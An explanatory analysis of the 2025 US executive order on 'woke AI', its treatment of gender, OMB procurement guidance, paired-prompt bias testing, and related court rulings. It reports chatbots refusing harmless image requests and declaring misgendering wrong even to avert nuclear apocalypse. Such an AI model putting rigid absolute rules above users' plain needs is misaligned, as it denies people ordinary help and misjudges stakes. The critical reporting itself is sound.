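# The 2025 "Preventing Woke AI" order and its treatment of gender ideology

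## What the July 2025 order says, and what it says about gender

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. "Woke" is a now mostly disparaging term for progressive views on race, sex and gender. The order lets US federal agencies buy large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, only if they meet two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, together called the "Unbiased AI Principles". Its main example of bias is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning efforts to widen opportunity and representation for disadvantaged groups, and it lists "transgenderism" among the concepts that DEI includes.

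The order applies to the AI models that federal agencies buy, and does not govern what a company's chatbot may tell the public. Like any customer, an agency can write its requirements into a contract and end the contract if the supplier doesn't meet them. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the sale and keep selling the same model to everyone else. The terms can still affect products outside government, because maintaining two versions of a model costs money, and a developer that adjusts a model for federal buyers may find it simpler to sell that version to everyone.

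Section 1 of *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) says that the government should be reluctant to regulate how privately sold AI models work, but that as a buyer it has an "obligation not to procure models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

### The setting in 2025

The administration had set out its position on gender six months earlier in Executive Order 14168, which Trump signed on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. That order does not mention AI. Section 2 of *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, defines sex as "an individual's immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines a female as a person who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as a person who belongs, at conception,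 to the sex that produces the small one. It describes gender identity as a "fully internal and subjective sense of self" that cannot replace sex. It defines "gender ideology" as replacing biological sex with "an ever-shifting concept of self-assessed gender identity" and demanding that institutions accept as true the claim, which the order treats as false, that males can become women and females can become men. The term also covers the idea of a wide spectrum of genders unconnected to sex.

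These definitions from Executive Order 14168 govern "all Executive interpretation of and application of Federal law and administration policy". The order also requires agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender" in their policies and bars the use of federal funds to promote gender ideology. It gave each agency 120 days to report on its progress, including any requirements it had placed on contractors.

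The administration published America's AI Action Plan, its general AI strategy, on the same day as the order. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the three recommendations under the plan's heading on free speech and "American values". The government should contract only with developers of leading LLMs whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The Commerce Department should test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards body, should remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. None of these mentions gender. The order turned the first recommendation into an instruction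 to agencies.

NIST had not published the revised framework by late August 2026, thirteen months later. On 21 August the front page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still carried a notice that a new version was in progress. The page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) mentions the Action Plan's instruction but also reproduces the 2023 summary, including its warning that uncontrolled AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes". NIST moved faster on an unrelated document, its digital identity guidelines. The final version, from August 2025, does not contain the word "equity", which had appeared more than 30 times in the first two drafts, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025).

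### The purpose section and "transgenderism"

The order has five sections, and only the first, which states its purpose, addresses gender. That section calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. It says that "in the AI context" DEI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how race and sex appear in a model's outputs, incorporating certain concepts, and discriminating by race or sex. It gives five examples of these concepts: critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

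The order uses the word "transgenderism" once and does not define it. Section 2 defines only "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system". In ordinary use, "transgenderism" can mean the fact of being transgender or, among critics, a doctrine about gender, and which meaning is intended matters a good deal here. It is also unclear what it means for a model to "incorporate" the concept. A model might explain what the word "transgender" means, use the pronouns a user asks for, or state as settled fact that a transgender woman is a woman. The order does not distinguish between these cases, but someone who objects to the last need not object to the first, and a model that could not explain the word would be a poor reference tool.

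The order does not use the term "gender ideology", which the administration had defined, or refer to Executive Order 14168. The only earlier order that section 1 cites is Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, on trustworthy AI in government. An official who wanted to read "transgenderism" as a synonym for "gender ideology" would have to make that connection themselves.

Two arguments could supply it, though neither is conclusive. The first is that Section 1 of the order uses the word "sex", and the January definitions govern how the executive branch interprets administration policy. An official reading of distorted "factual information about race or sex" would therefore presumably take sex to mean immutable biological classification. On that reading, a model that described sex as changeable would be distorting a fact. The second is that if federal funds may not promote gender ideology,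 an agency could argue that it may not pay for a model that does. But that argument would rest on Executive Order 14168 alone and would have been just as available if Trump had never signed the order on AI.

### Where the three examples came from

Section 1 supports its case with three incidents, without naming a model, company or date. All three match events at Google in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot was new.

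In the first, a model asked for pictures of historical figures changed the race or sex of some of them; the order mentions Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope. DESIblitz, a British online magazine, described two such images from Gemini: a group of Founding Fathers that included a Black man, and a group of German soldiers from the Second World War that included a Black man and an Asian woman. In the second, a model would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, addressed both kinds of failure. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Raghavan added that the model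 had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped the feature from generating images of people, as a pause, three weeks after launching it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called the bias "totally unacceptable", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*.

This account partly supports the order's explanation that the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google deliberately tuned for diversity, but says it did not intend the false history or the refusals. The distinction matters because the operative part of the order concerns judgments that developers encode "intentionally".

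The third incident, which the order describes in one sentence, is the one about gender. A model's answer was that it would be wrong to "misgender" someone even if doing so was necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. To misgender someone is to refer to them as a gender other than the one they identify with. The model was almost certainly Gemini. The New American, a conservative magazine, reported that on 24 February 2024 the X account The Rabbit Hole posted the question "Is it okay to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to stop a nuclear apocalypse?" with Gemini's reply. Jenner is a former Olympic champion and a well-known transgender woman. The reply began: "No, one should not misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse."

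Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* quotes more of Gemini's answer. The next lines described the question as "a complex one" with "no easy answer", and then began to set out considerations, starting with the harm of misgendering. So the order's sentence is a fair paraphrase of how the answer opened, but it omits the hedging that followed. The hedge is not much of a defence, because most people would think that the question has an easy answer and that Gemini's was wrong.

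The incident is weaker as evidence of a bias peculiar to one company. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, called the reply "extremely alarming" on 25 February. The same day Robert Graham, a technology commentator, posted a nearly identical answer from Grok to the same question, which said no one should misgender Jenner "or anyone else" for any reason. The Daily Dot, which reported the exchange, said other users got more nuanced replies from Grok, though these also came down against misgendering. It traced the question's format to 2023, when a user asked ChatGPT whether it would utter a racial slur to prevent a nuclear war and ChatGPT answered that a slur is never permissible. Musk had promoted Grok as an anti-woke alternative, so xAI is unlikely to have instructed it to answer this way. A better explanation is that several models had learned in training to treat certain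 prohibitions as absolute.

These replies are screenshots of single answers, and the same model can answer the same question differently on another try. The Gemini and Grok replies date from February 2024, seventeen months before the order, and the ChatGPT reply is older. They don't show how the models that agencies buy now would answer.

The order's examples also fit oddly with its definition of an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses to user prompts". Two of the three are about pictures, and Google had built the picture feature on a separate image model, Imagen 2. The order leaves it to later guidance whether its principles should apply to models other than LLMs. Of the three incidents, only the one about misgendering clearly involves the type of output the order regulates. In its fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal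 Government* (2025), the White House kept that incident but dropped the refusal to celebrate white people, cutting the list to two.

### What agencies and vendors must do

Section 3 directs agency heads to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to make clear when the reliable evidence on a point has gaps or conflicts. Ideological neutrality requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to "manipulate responses" to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

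Section 3 names only one ideology, "DEI", and does not mention sex, gender, race or "transgenderism". Section 2 does not define DEI, so the list in section 1 is the closest thing to a definition, and a vendor's lawyer would have good reason to consider it. But the duty that binds agencies applies to gender only indirectly. An official must first decide that "DEI" in section 3 means what it does in section 1, then that a given output incorporates "transgenderism", and then that the output amounts to manipulation in favour of a dogma. The words "such as" also leave the list of dogmas open, so an agency could object to a slant in some other direction.

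The exception for judgments that are prompted or readily accessible allows much that the order would otherwise forbid. Suppose an agency employee asks a model for the best case for letting people change the sex marker on their passports. The reply will be one-sided, but the user prompted it, so the developer has broken no rule. "Readily accessible" covers cases where the slant comes from the developer and the user can find out about it. Section 4 puts this into practice through guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out the order. The guidance must let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything), specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Where practicable, it must avoid requiring vendors to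 disclose model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

Read generously, this exception turns neutrality into a rule about disclosure. A developer could instruct its model to use whatever pronouns a person prefers, publish the instruction, and comply with the order. A stricter reading is also possible, because the exception belongs to the sentence about developers, and the ban on manipulating responses in favour of DEI has no exception. Section 4 gives the stricter reading some support, because it offers disclosure as a way to satisfy the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", not the whole second principle. In practice, it is hard to see how an official would tell a disclosed judgment from a disclosed manipulation. The order also does not define "end user". For a chatbot on an agency's public website, the end user could be the agency that bought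 the model or the citizen typing into it, and the citizen may be unable to see a system prompt that the vendor shows to the agency.

Section 4 gave OMB 120 days to write the guidance. It was due on 20 November 2025, and OMB issued its memo on 11 December. The order directed OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and leave vendors room for different approaches. It did not set a test for neutrality or a passing score, or name a body to run an evaluation.

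The order also directs OMB to "make exceptions as appropriate" for LLMs in national security systems, which federal law defines as systems involved in intelligence, the command of military forces, weapons and similar work. The exception therefore applies to particular systems, not to the Defense Department as a whole, and the order's definition of "agency" expressly includes military departments. In October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo supporting both principles, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

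The order is enforced through contracts. Every federal contract for an LLM signed after the OMB guidance must require compliance with the principles, and agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable and where the contracts allow it. A vendor that fails to comply gets a "reasonable period to cure" the problem. If the agency then terminates the contract, it must charge the vendor for decommissioning, the cost of removing the model from government use. The order sets no amount or cap for this charge and does not specify whether it includes the cost of moving to a replacement. How much a vendor risks depends on the terms agencies write. For many agencies, those terms now come from a 2026 clause by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts.

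Under Section 5(c), the order "is not intended to, and does not, create any right or benefit" that a party could enforce against the United States, its agencies, its staff "or any other person". Executive Order 14168 contains the same clause. An advocacy group that thinks an agency's chatbot promotes "transgenderism" therefore cannot sue under the order to have it removed, nor can a transgender employee who thinks the chatbot is biased the other way. A losing bidder cannot use the order to force an agency to reject a rival's model. A vendor whose contract is terminated can still dispute the termination under the contract, and First Amendment objections to the order do not depend on any right the order creates.

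## The dispute over whether the order is lawful and neutral

David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, designed the order, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). They argue that developers had imposed a political slant on some models and that the government should not pay for it. Sacks told reporters that federal contracts would hold LLMs to a standard of accuracy and truthfulness, and that "really DEI is the main one" among the biases at issue. The conservative activist Christopher Rufo welcomed the order in a post that Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025) reproduces. Rufo wrote that agencies would no longer buy systems that "argue that misgendering someone is worse than a nuclear apocalypse".

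This case is persuasive for Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers, where Google had tuned for diversity and got false history. A model without any imposed slant is harder to define. Developers have to train a raw model to answer questions at all, and that training involves choices about what a good answer is. *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (Oremus, 2025) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead work on machine learning ethics at Twitter, as saying that political neutrality in an AI model is "not a thing". Her example was gun control, where an answer that splits the difference between Republicans and Democrats may look liberal to a Texan, conservative to a New Yorker, and radical to someone in France or Malaysia.

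Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, partly agrees. In the podcast *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 1 August 2025), Rozenshtein distinguished two meanings of neutrality. A strictly neutral model would have no worldview, which Rozenshtein considers impossible. In the looser sense, a neutral model would be tolerant and open-minded across a wide range of opinion. That is itself a liberal commitment, but Rozenshtein thinks a government can reasonably want it in its software.

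Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, objects that the order isn't neutral even in the looser sense. Jain told Oremus that it rules out certain left-leaning views but no right-leaning ones. Jain expected officials to treat "anything providing information about transgender care" as woke, and said this would be "inherently a point of view".

Jain is right that the examples all come from one side. The rule is more even-handed, since it could also apply to a conservative slant. But officials applying an undefined word will look to the examples, and Sacks's remark about DEI points them in the same direction. The prediction about transgender care is a guess about enforcement, and nothing in the order's text makes medical information a form of "transgenderism", but there is some precedent for broad readings. In February 2025, the federal workplace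 safety agency told staff to throw away wallet cards with language that "can be interpreted" as concerning DEI or gender ideology. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland recounts the episode in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump* (2025) and notes that the agency also took down publications on subjects such as ergonomics in nursing homes.

Some people who had feared a harsher order were relieved. Neil Chilson of the right-leaning Abundance Institute told Oremus that the worries were "overblown" and that companies could easily comply. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, disliked the "woke AI" label but called the text "pretty reasonable", as long as officials focus on disclosure and don't drift into ideological pressure. The right wasn't unanimous. In *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real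 Problem*, the R Street think tank, which supports the AI Action Plan, warns of government overreach.

### An illustration: a trans woman at work

Suppose a federal employee asks an agency's chatbot whether a trans woman is a woman. The employee then asks it to draft an email about a colleague, a trans woman who uses "she", and to use that pronoun. The right response to these ordinary requests depends on what neutrality means.

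If it means the government's own definitions, the answer is no, because Executive Order 14168 defines sex as fixed at conception. A model that applied this definition consistently would also write "he" in the email, or avoid pronouns, against the employee's instruction. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) says a company might respond this way, by limiting gender to two sexes or programming its model to treat Trump's executive orders as authoritative. The model would then favor one administration's views instead of being neutral, and it would need changing whenever a new president changed the definition.

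People who disagree about whether a trans woman is a woman usually agree on the biological facts about her. They disagree about whether the word "woman" should depend on biology or on how a person lives and identifies. More evidence about her would not resolve that disagreement, so the order's truth-seeking principle doesn't settle it.

The model could answer the question better by explaining that some people and laws define "woman" by biological sex, that others include trans women, and that current federal policy takes the first view. That approach wouldn't work for the email, which has to use some pronoun or awkwardly avoid them all, and each of those choices will seem partisan to somebody.

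Following the user's framing has the opposite strengths. The employee asked for "she", so the user prompted the judgment, which the order expressly allows. A second employee who asked for "he" would get "he". This is even-handed between the two employees, though not between them and the person they are writing about. But the opening question has no framing to follow, so the developer still has to choose a default.

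Under the disclosure reading, the developer can choose any default as long as it publishes it. A system prompt telling the model to answer yes or one telling it to answer no would satisfy the rule, provided the employee could find it. This is the most workable of the four readings and the least like neutrality in the everyday sense, and it depends on the generous reading of the order's disclosure exception.

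### What the government may buy and what it may punish

The legal dispute is mostly about the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting speech because of the view it expresses. Under established rules, the government may prefer one viewpoint to another when it speaks or buys something for its own use. But under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, it may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it could have refused the benefit altogether. An agency can therefore decline to buy a chatbot whose answers it dislikes, but it can't refuse to deal with a company because of what the company tells everyone else.

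Rozenshtein's analysis is the fullest defence of the order's legality. Rozenshtein thinks the purpose section reads like a culture-war statement and would be "a huge problem" if it were the whole order. But Rozenshtein finds the operative sections so much more sober that a different person might have written them, perhaps to "quarantine" the opening. The missing definition of DEI fits this theory, although Rozenshtein admits to having no inside information.

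The next step in the argument is government speech, for which Rozenshtein relies on *Rust v. Sullivan*. In that 1991 case, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the government withhold family-planning money from projects that counselled patients about abortion. The counselling was protected speech, but the government did not have to fund it. Later cases set limits. In one, the court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. (Rozenshtein misremembered this as a duty to promote abstinence, but the principle is the same.) The government had argued that money is fungible, so a grant for one purpose frees a group's other funds for speech the government opposes. The court did not accept that this justified controlling what recipients said outside the funded programme.

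Rozenshtein puts the order "pretty clearly" on the permitted side of this line, because a company may still sell a "WokeGPT" to any other buyer. The disclosure terms also look constitutional. Under *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court case on advertising, the government may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information, such as the ingredients in food. The contents of a system prompt are a matter of fact, and a buyer has good reason to ask what it is buying. Rozenshtein's written article concluded that the order is "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable, "if imperfectly articulated", according to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*.

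Rozenshtein's argument is weakest on spillover, the possibility that the order changes how models talk to the general public. He concedes that such a change could support a First Amendment challenge, but he doubts it will happen. The basic training of a model uses so much text that a developer can hardly aim it at one political outcome, whereas a developer can easily write a different system prompt for each customer. But this leaves out fine-tuning, the further training in which a developer teaches a model how to behave. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, the other guest on the podcast, said people had raised First Amendment concerns about that stage. Fine-tuning is harder to duplicate for each customer than a system prompt, so it is the likelier route for spillover.

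The order's critics expect it to affect the AI products the public uses. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) notes that the government buys enough software for its terms to affect the whole industry. In the Brennan Center's scenario, a student using ChatGPT to research climate change would get much the same answers as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepts that the government may buy only services that reflect its views, but argues that it may not use that power to influence what information the public can get. EFF and Rozenshtein are therefore close on the law. They differ mainly on whether the order would affect the public's AI products, which nobody could know in the summer of 2025.

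A challenger could also argue that the order reaches a company's public products. The sentence about developers could be read that way on its own, because it forbids them to encode ideological judgments into "an LLM's outputs" without limiting this to the model an agency is buying. But the contract terms the order prescribes apply only to "the procured LLM", and a court trying to uphold the order would surely rely on that.

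Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, takes a much harder line. In letters to the heads of Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, Markey (2025) called the effort "patently unconstitutional" and urged the companies to fight it. He argues that firms with federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars have a strong incentive to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration, whatever the contracts technically require. Markey wrote on the day of the signing, conceded that the details were unclear, and quoted the Action Plan's phrase "top-down ideological bias", which the order itself does not contain. The incentive he describes is real, but his letters don't show that it is unlawful or address the government's freedom to choose what it buys.

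The Brennan Center makes a narrower and stronger version of the argument. If a chatbot's answer offended the administration and went viral, and officials then threatened the company's contracts to force changes, they would be penalising it for a viewpoint. That could violate the First Amendment even if the order is valid on paper. The Center cites Trump's threat, later dropped, to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's company SpaceX after the two men fell out. It also acknowledges that the order gives vendors latitude, and that companies may get by with reassuring messages and few real changes. Jain and Arnold likewise think the outcome depends on enforcement.

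Another objection is that the order is too vague. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires rules clear enough for people to know what they forbid. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) argues that developers must guess what counts as ideological bias. To show how loosely "truth" can be interpreted, it cites letters from Missouri's attorney general accusing Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta of disregarding "objective historical facts" because chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, although any such ranking is an opinion. However, courts usually demand less precision from a buyer's specifications than from a law with penalties, and no vendor has yet lost a contract over "transgenderism", so courts have had no such case to examine.

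### Who could sue

To bring a case in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A vendor that lost a contract over its model's answers would have standing, and one that had to accept the terms to bid would have a good claim to it. An employee who dislikes a chatbot's answer about gender would struggle to show an injury that courts recognise. A member of the public who thinks ChatGPT has become less willing to discuss transgender people would also struggle, because they would have to prove that the order, rather than OpenAI's own commercial judgment, caused the change.

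That leaves very few plausible plaintiffs, and they are companies with reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Rozenshtein predicted that no one would sue, since a big AI company would not want to take its largest potential customer to court. No lawsuit against the order itself appears to have been reported so far, although related orders have drawn many. Universities, charities, cities and states could challenge those orders because they receive federal money, but they don't sell language models.

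### Rulings on gender and grants

Courts have been fairly hostile to bans on promoting "gender ideology" with federal grants, which stem from Executive Order 14168. In September 2025 Judge William Smith in Rhode Island ruled for arts groups that had challenged the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) over its plan to disfavour applications that promote gender ideology. The ACLU's *Court Rules in Favor of Artists, Free Speech* reports that Smith called this "a viewpoint-based restriction on private speech". He permanently barred the NEA from enforcing its conditions against the plaintiffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gender Ideology Prohibition for Grants Flouts First Amendment* (2025). The most important difference between an arts grant and a software purchase here is that the NEA pays artists to express their own ideas to the public, whereas an agency buys a chatbot to do the agency's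 work. The ruling would be more relevant if officials used contracts to change the models that companies offer everyone.

The main case on health grants is unresolved. In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *San Francisco A.I.D.S. Foundation v. Trump* (2025), partly granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while a case proceeds, against orders on DEI and gender ideology. The government appealed. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold in *San Francisco AIDS Foundation v. Trump* (2026) to await two other decisions. The government filed further arguments on 21 July in Shumate, McArthur and colleagues' *Supplemental Brief for Appellants* (2026). The plaintiffs also claim that the gender provisions violate equal protection. That claim would be hard to apply to the order on AI, which concerns what software produces and withholds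 no service from transgender people.

The Ninth Circuit issued one of the awaited decisions, *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), on 26 May 2026. It upheld part of an injunction that restored research grants to University of California researchers. The court thought the terminations were probably viewpoint discrimination, according to Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants*. The court also separated constitutional claims from claims to enforce a grant as a contract, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court for money claims against the government. An AI vendor could likewise have to bring its free-speech claim in one court and its claim for payment in another.

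In August, a divided Ninth Circuit panel mostly upheld a block on transport and housing grant terms that barred local governments from promoting "gender ideology". Law360's *9th Circ. Panel Largely Upholds Block On Feds' Grant Terms* reports that the panel did so because the agencies had probably exceeded their powers. Such a ruling depends on the law behind each grant programme, and it would not show that the government lacks power to choose its own software.

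### Rulings on DEI and contracts

The government has done better in cases about DEI. In February 2025 Judge Adam Abelson in Maryland blocked parts of two January orders. One told agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts, and the other required contractors to certify that they ran no unlawful DEI programmes. Abelson found that some provisions were too vague, partly because the orders did not define "DEI", and that others discriminated by viewpoint.

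A unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, reversed that decision on 6 February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block* (2026) reported. The panel found that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge one provision, which had ordered a report on enforcement, because the attorney general had already delivered the report, according to Law and the Workplace's *Fourth Circuit Allows DEI-Related Executive Orders to Proceed* (2026). It agreed that they could challenge the termination and certification provisions, but thought their facial challenge, which attacks a rule as written, would probably fail. Pillsbury's *Fourth Circuit Anti-DEI Executive Orders Likely Not Facially Unconstitutional* notes that challenges to particular agency actions remain possible. A company objecting to the order on AI might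 therefore have to wait until an agency rejects its model or ends its contract.

Three days after the ruling, the government notified the Ninth Circuit of it in the San Francisco case (U.S. Department of Justice, *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that the Fourth Circuit had not considered any First Amendment claim against the gender provisions (San Francisco AIDS Foundation, *Plaintiffs' Response to Notice of Supplemental Authority*, 2026). They were right to draw this distinction, because the government's wins on DEI don't establish that it may restrict speech about gender.

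On 26 March 2026 Trump signed a further order, which bars contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Contractors that don't comply risk losing their contracts and being investigated under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. In Abelson's next ruling, on 14 October, the judge declined to block the order, as Wiessner (2026) reported in *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*. The judge read it as covering only intentional discrimination by race or ethnicity, which federal law already forbids. A separate challenge by 19 states and Washington, D.C., is pending in the same court.

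That reasoning would not help the government defend the AI order. Abelson could read the contractor order narrowly because existing discrimination law defines what is illegal. No law forbids a chatbot from describing a trans woman as a woman, so a judge could not limit "transgenderism" to something already prohibited. The government would have to defend the order as a choice about what to buy, which Rozenshtein thinks is its strongest argument.

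### The Anthropic rulings

The closest case to an AI vendor suing over its values involves Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and is unrelated to gender or this order. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, mentions a district court decision against the designation alongside decisions that blocked Trump's orders against law firms.

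In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

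The California decision concerns punishment for what a company said, which the unconstitutional conditions doctrine forbids. An agency that rejected a chatbot over its answers about gender would not be punishing the developer in that sense, but one that blacklisted the developer might be. The appeals ruling suggests that a blacklisted vendor could still lose if judges accepted a security argument from the government. The dispute also qualifies Rozenshtein's prediction about lawsuits, since it shows that an AI company will sue the government when it has enough at stake.

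## The December 2025 guidance and the evidence vendors must give

OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the order's truth-seeking principle and shortens the one on neutrality. The order forbids models to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", but the memo omits "such as DEI". It never mentions DEI, gender or "transgenderism", and "woke" appears in it only as part of the order's title.

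The memo doesn't explain the omission. It can't amend the order, so an official could still use the list of suspect concepts in section 1. But the people who buy software for an agency will probably work from the memo and the contract terms based on it. Under those texts alone, a model that lectured users against gender transition would be as much of a problem as one that promoted it. The shorter wording partly addresses Samir Jain's complaint that the order is one-sided.

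The order sets a standard for a model's answers. The memo also changes what vendors have to do, by telling agencies to get enough information from them to judge whether a model meets that standard. Most of its guidance concerns which documents to request. The memo doesn't set a passing score or require the government to test anything.

### What vendors must supply

Every solicitation for an LLM must request four things:

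- an acceptable use policy, which sets out the uses the developer considers appropriate and inappropriate
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, for which an email inbox is enough

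Many developers already publish at least some of this, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's guide for contractors. Anthropic, for instance, has included a section on political bias in a system card. But the memo doesn't specify what a card must contain. Merve Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) compares two xAI cards, either of which would apparently satisfy the minimum. It reports that the Grok 4 card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what xAI had done about it, and that the Grok 4.1 card does not contain the word "bias".

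An agency may request more if its planned use calls for it. The memo's examples include the system prompt, the kinds of output the developer's filters block, the results and methods of any bias tests, and changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. An agency can also ask about tools that let it add its own instructions or make the model cite sources. Vought notes that agencies may want more documentation for chatbots that serve the public, and that neutrality will probably matter less than truth-seeking in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

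The memo lists the system prompt among the optional items, which is odd because the order named it first among the documents a vendor could disclose to be open about ideological judgments. Any instruction about pronouns or the definition of sex would probably appear in the system prompt, yet under the memo an agency can buy the model without asking to see the prompt. The memo also leaves open who counts as the "end user" of a public chatbot.

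### Penalties and complaints

The memo says agencies should mark the relevant documentation requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". A material term matters to the government's decision to award a contract or pay a bill. The label makes it easier for an agency to end a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It also increases the legal risk of making a false statement, and Crowell & Moring warn contractors about liability under the False Claims Act and exclusion from future contracts. Because the label applies to documentation, a vendor that truthfully reports a slant is safer than one that conceals it, even if their models give identical answers about gender. An agency can still decline to buy a model because it dislikes the slant the vendor reported.

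Users can complain through the vendor's feedback channel or through a process that each agency must create for its own staff. The memo doesn't say who should review the reports or how. If one employee reported a chatbot for calling a trans woman "she" and another reported it for refusing to, nothing in the memo would help the reviewing official decide which employee was right.

### Which models the memo covers, and until when

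The memo applies to any LLM an agency buys, including one that is part of other software. Agencies often buy through resellers, which may know little about how the developer trained the model, so the memo lets agencies consider what information a reseller can obtain. Agencies may also ask what the reseller has changed, for example by adding its own system prompt or fine-tuning the model.

Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they acquire under free, open-source licences, though they should check those models before using them. National security systems are exempt, but the memo encourages agencies to follow the guidance there where practicable. For image generators, agencies need only draw on the guidance when requesting documents, where practicable. Crowell & Moring call this flexibility notable because the order had criticised AI-generated pictures of historical figures.

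From the day of the memo, agencies had to include the terms in new solicitations. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend one. The memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

### Testing with paired prompts

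The memo gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as one example of how a vendor might test for bias. The tester gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compares the replies. On gender, one prompt might ask for a persuasive essay arguing that schools should let transgender girls play on girls' teams, and the other for one arguing that they should not. If the model writes five well-supported paragraphs for the first but only a short paragraph and a warning about harm for the second, it has treated the two sides unequally. The reverse result would count against it just as much. A single pair is weak evidence, so testers use many and average the results.

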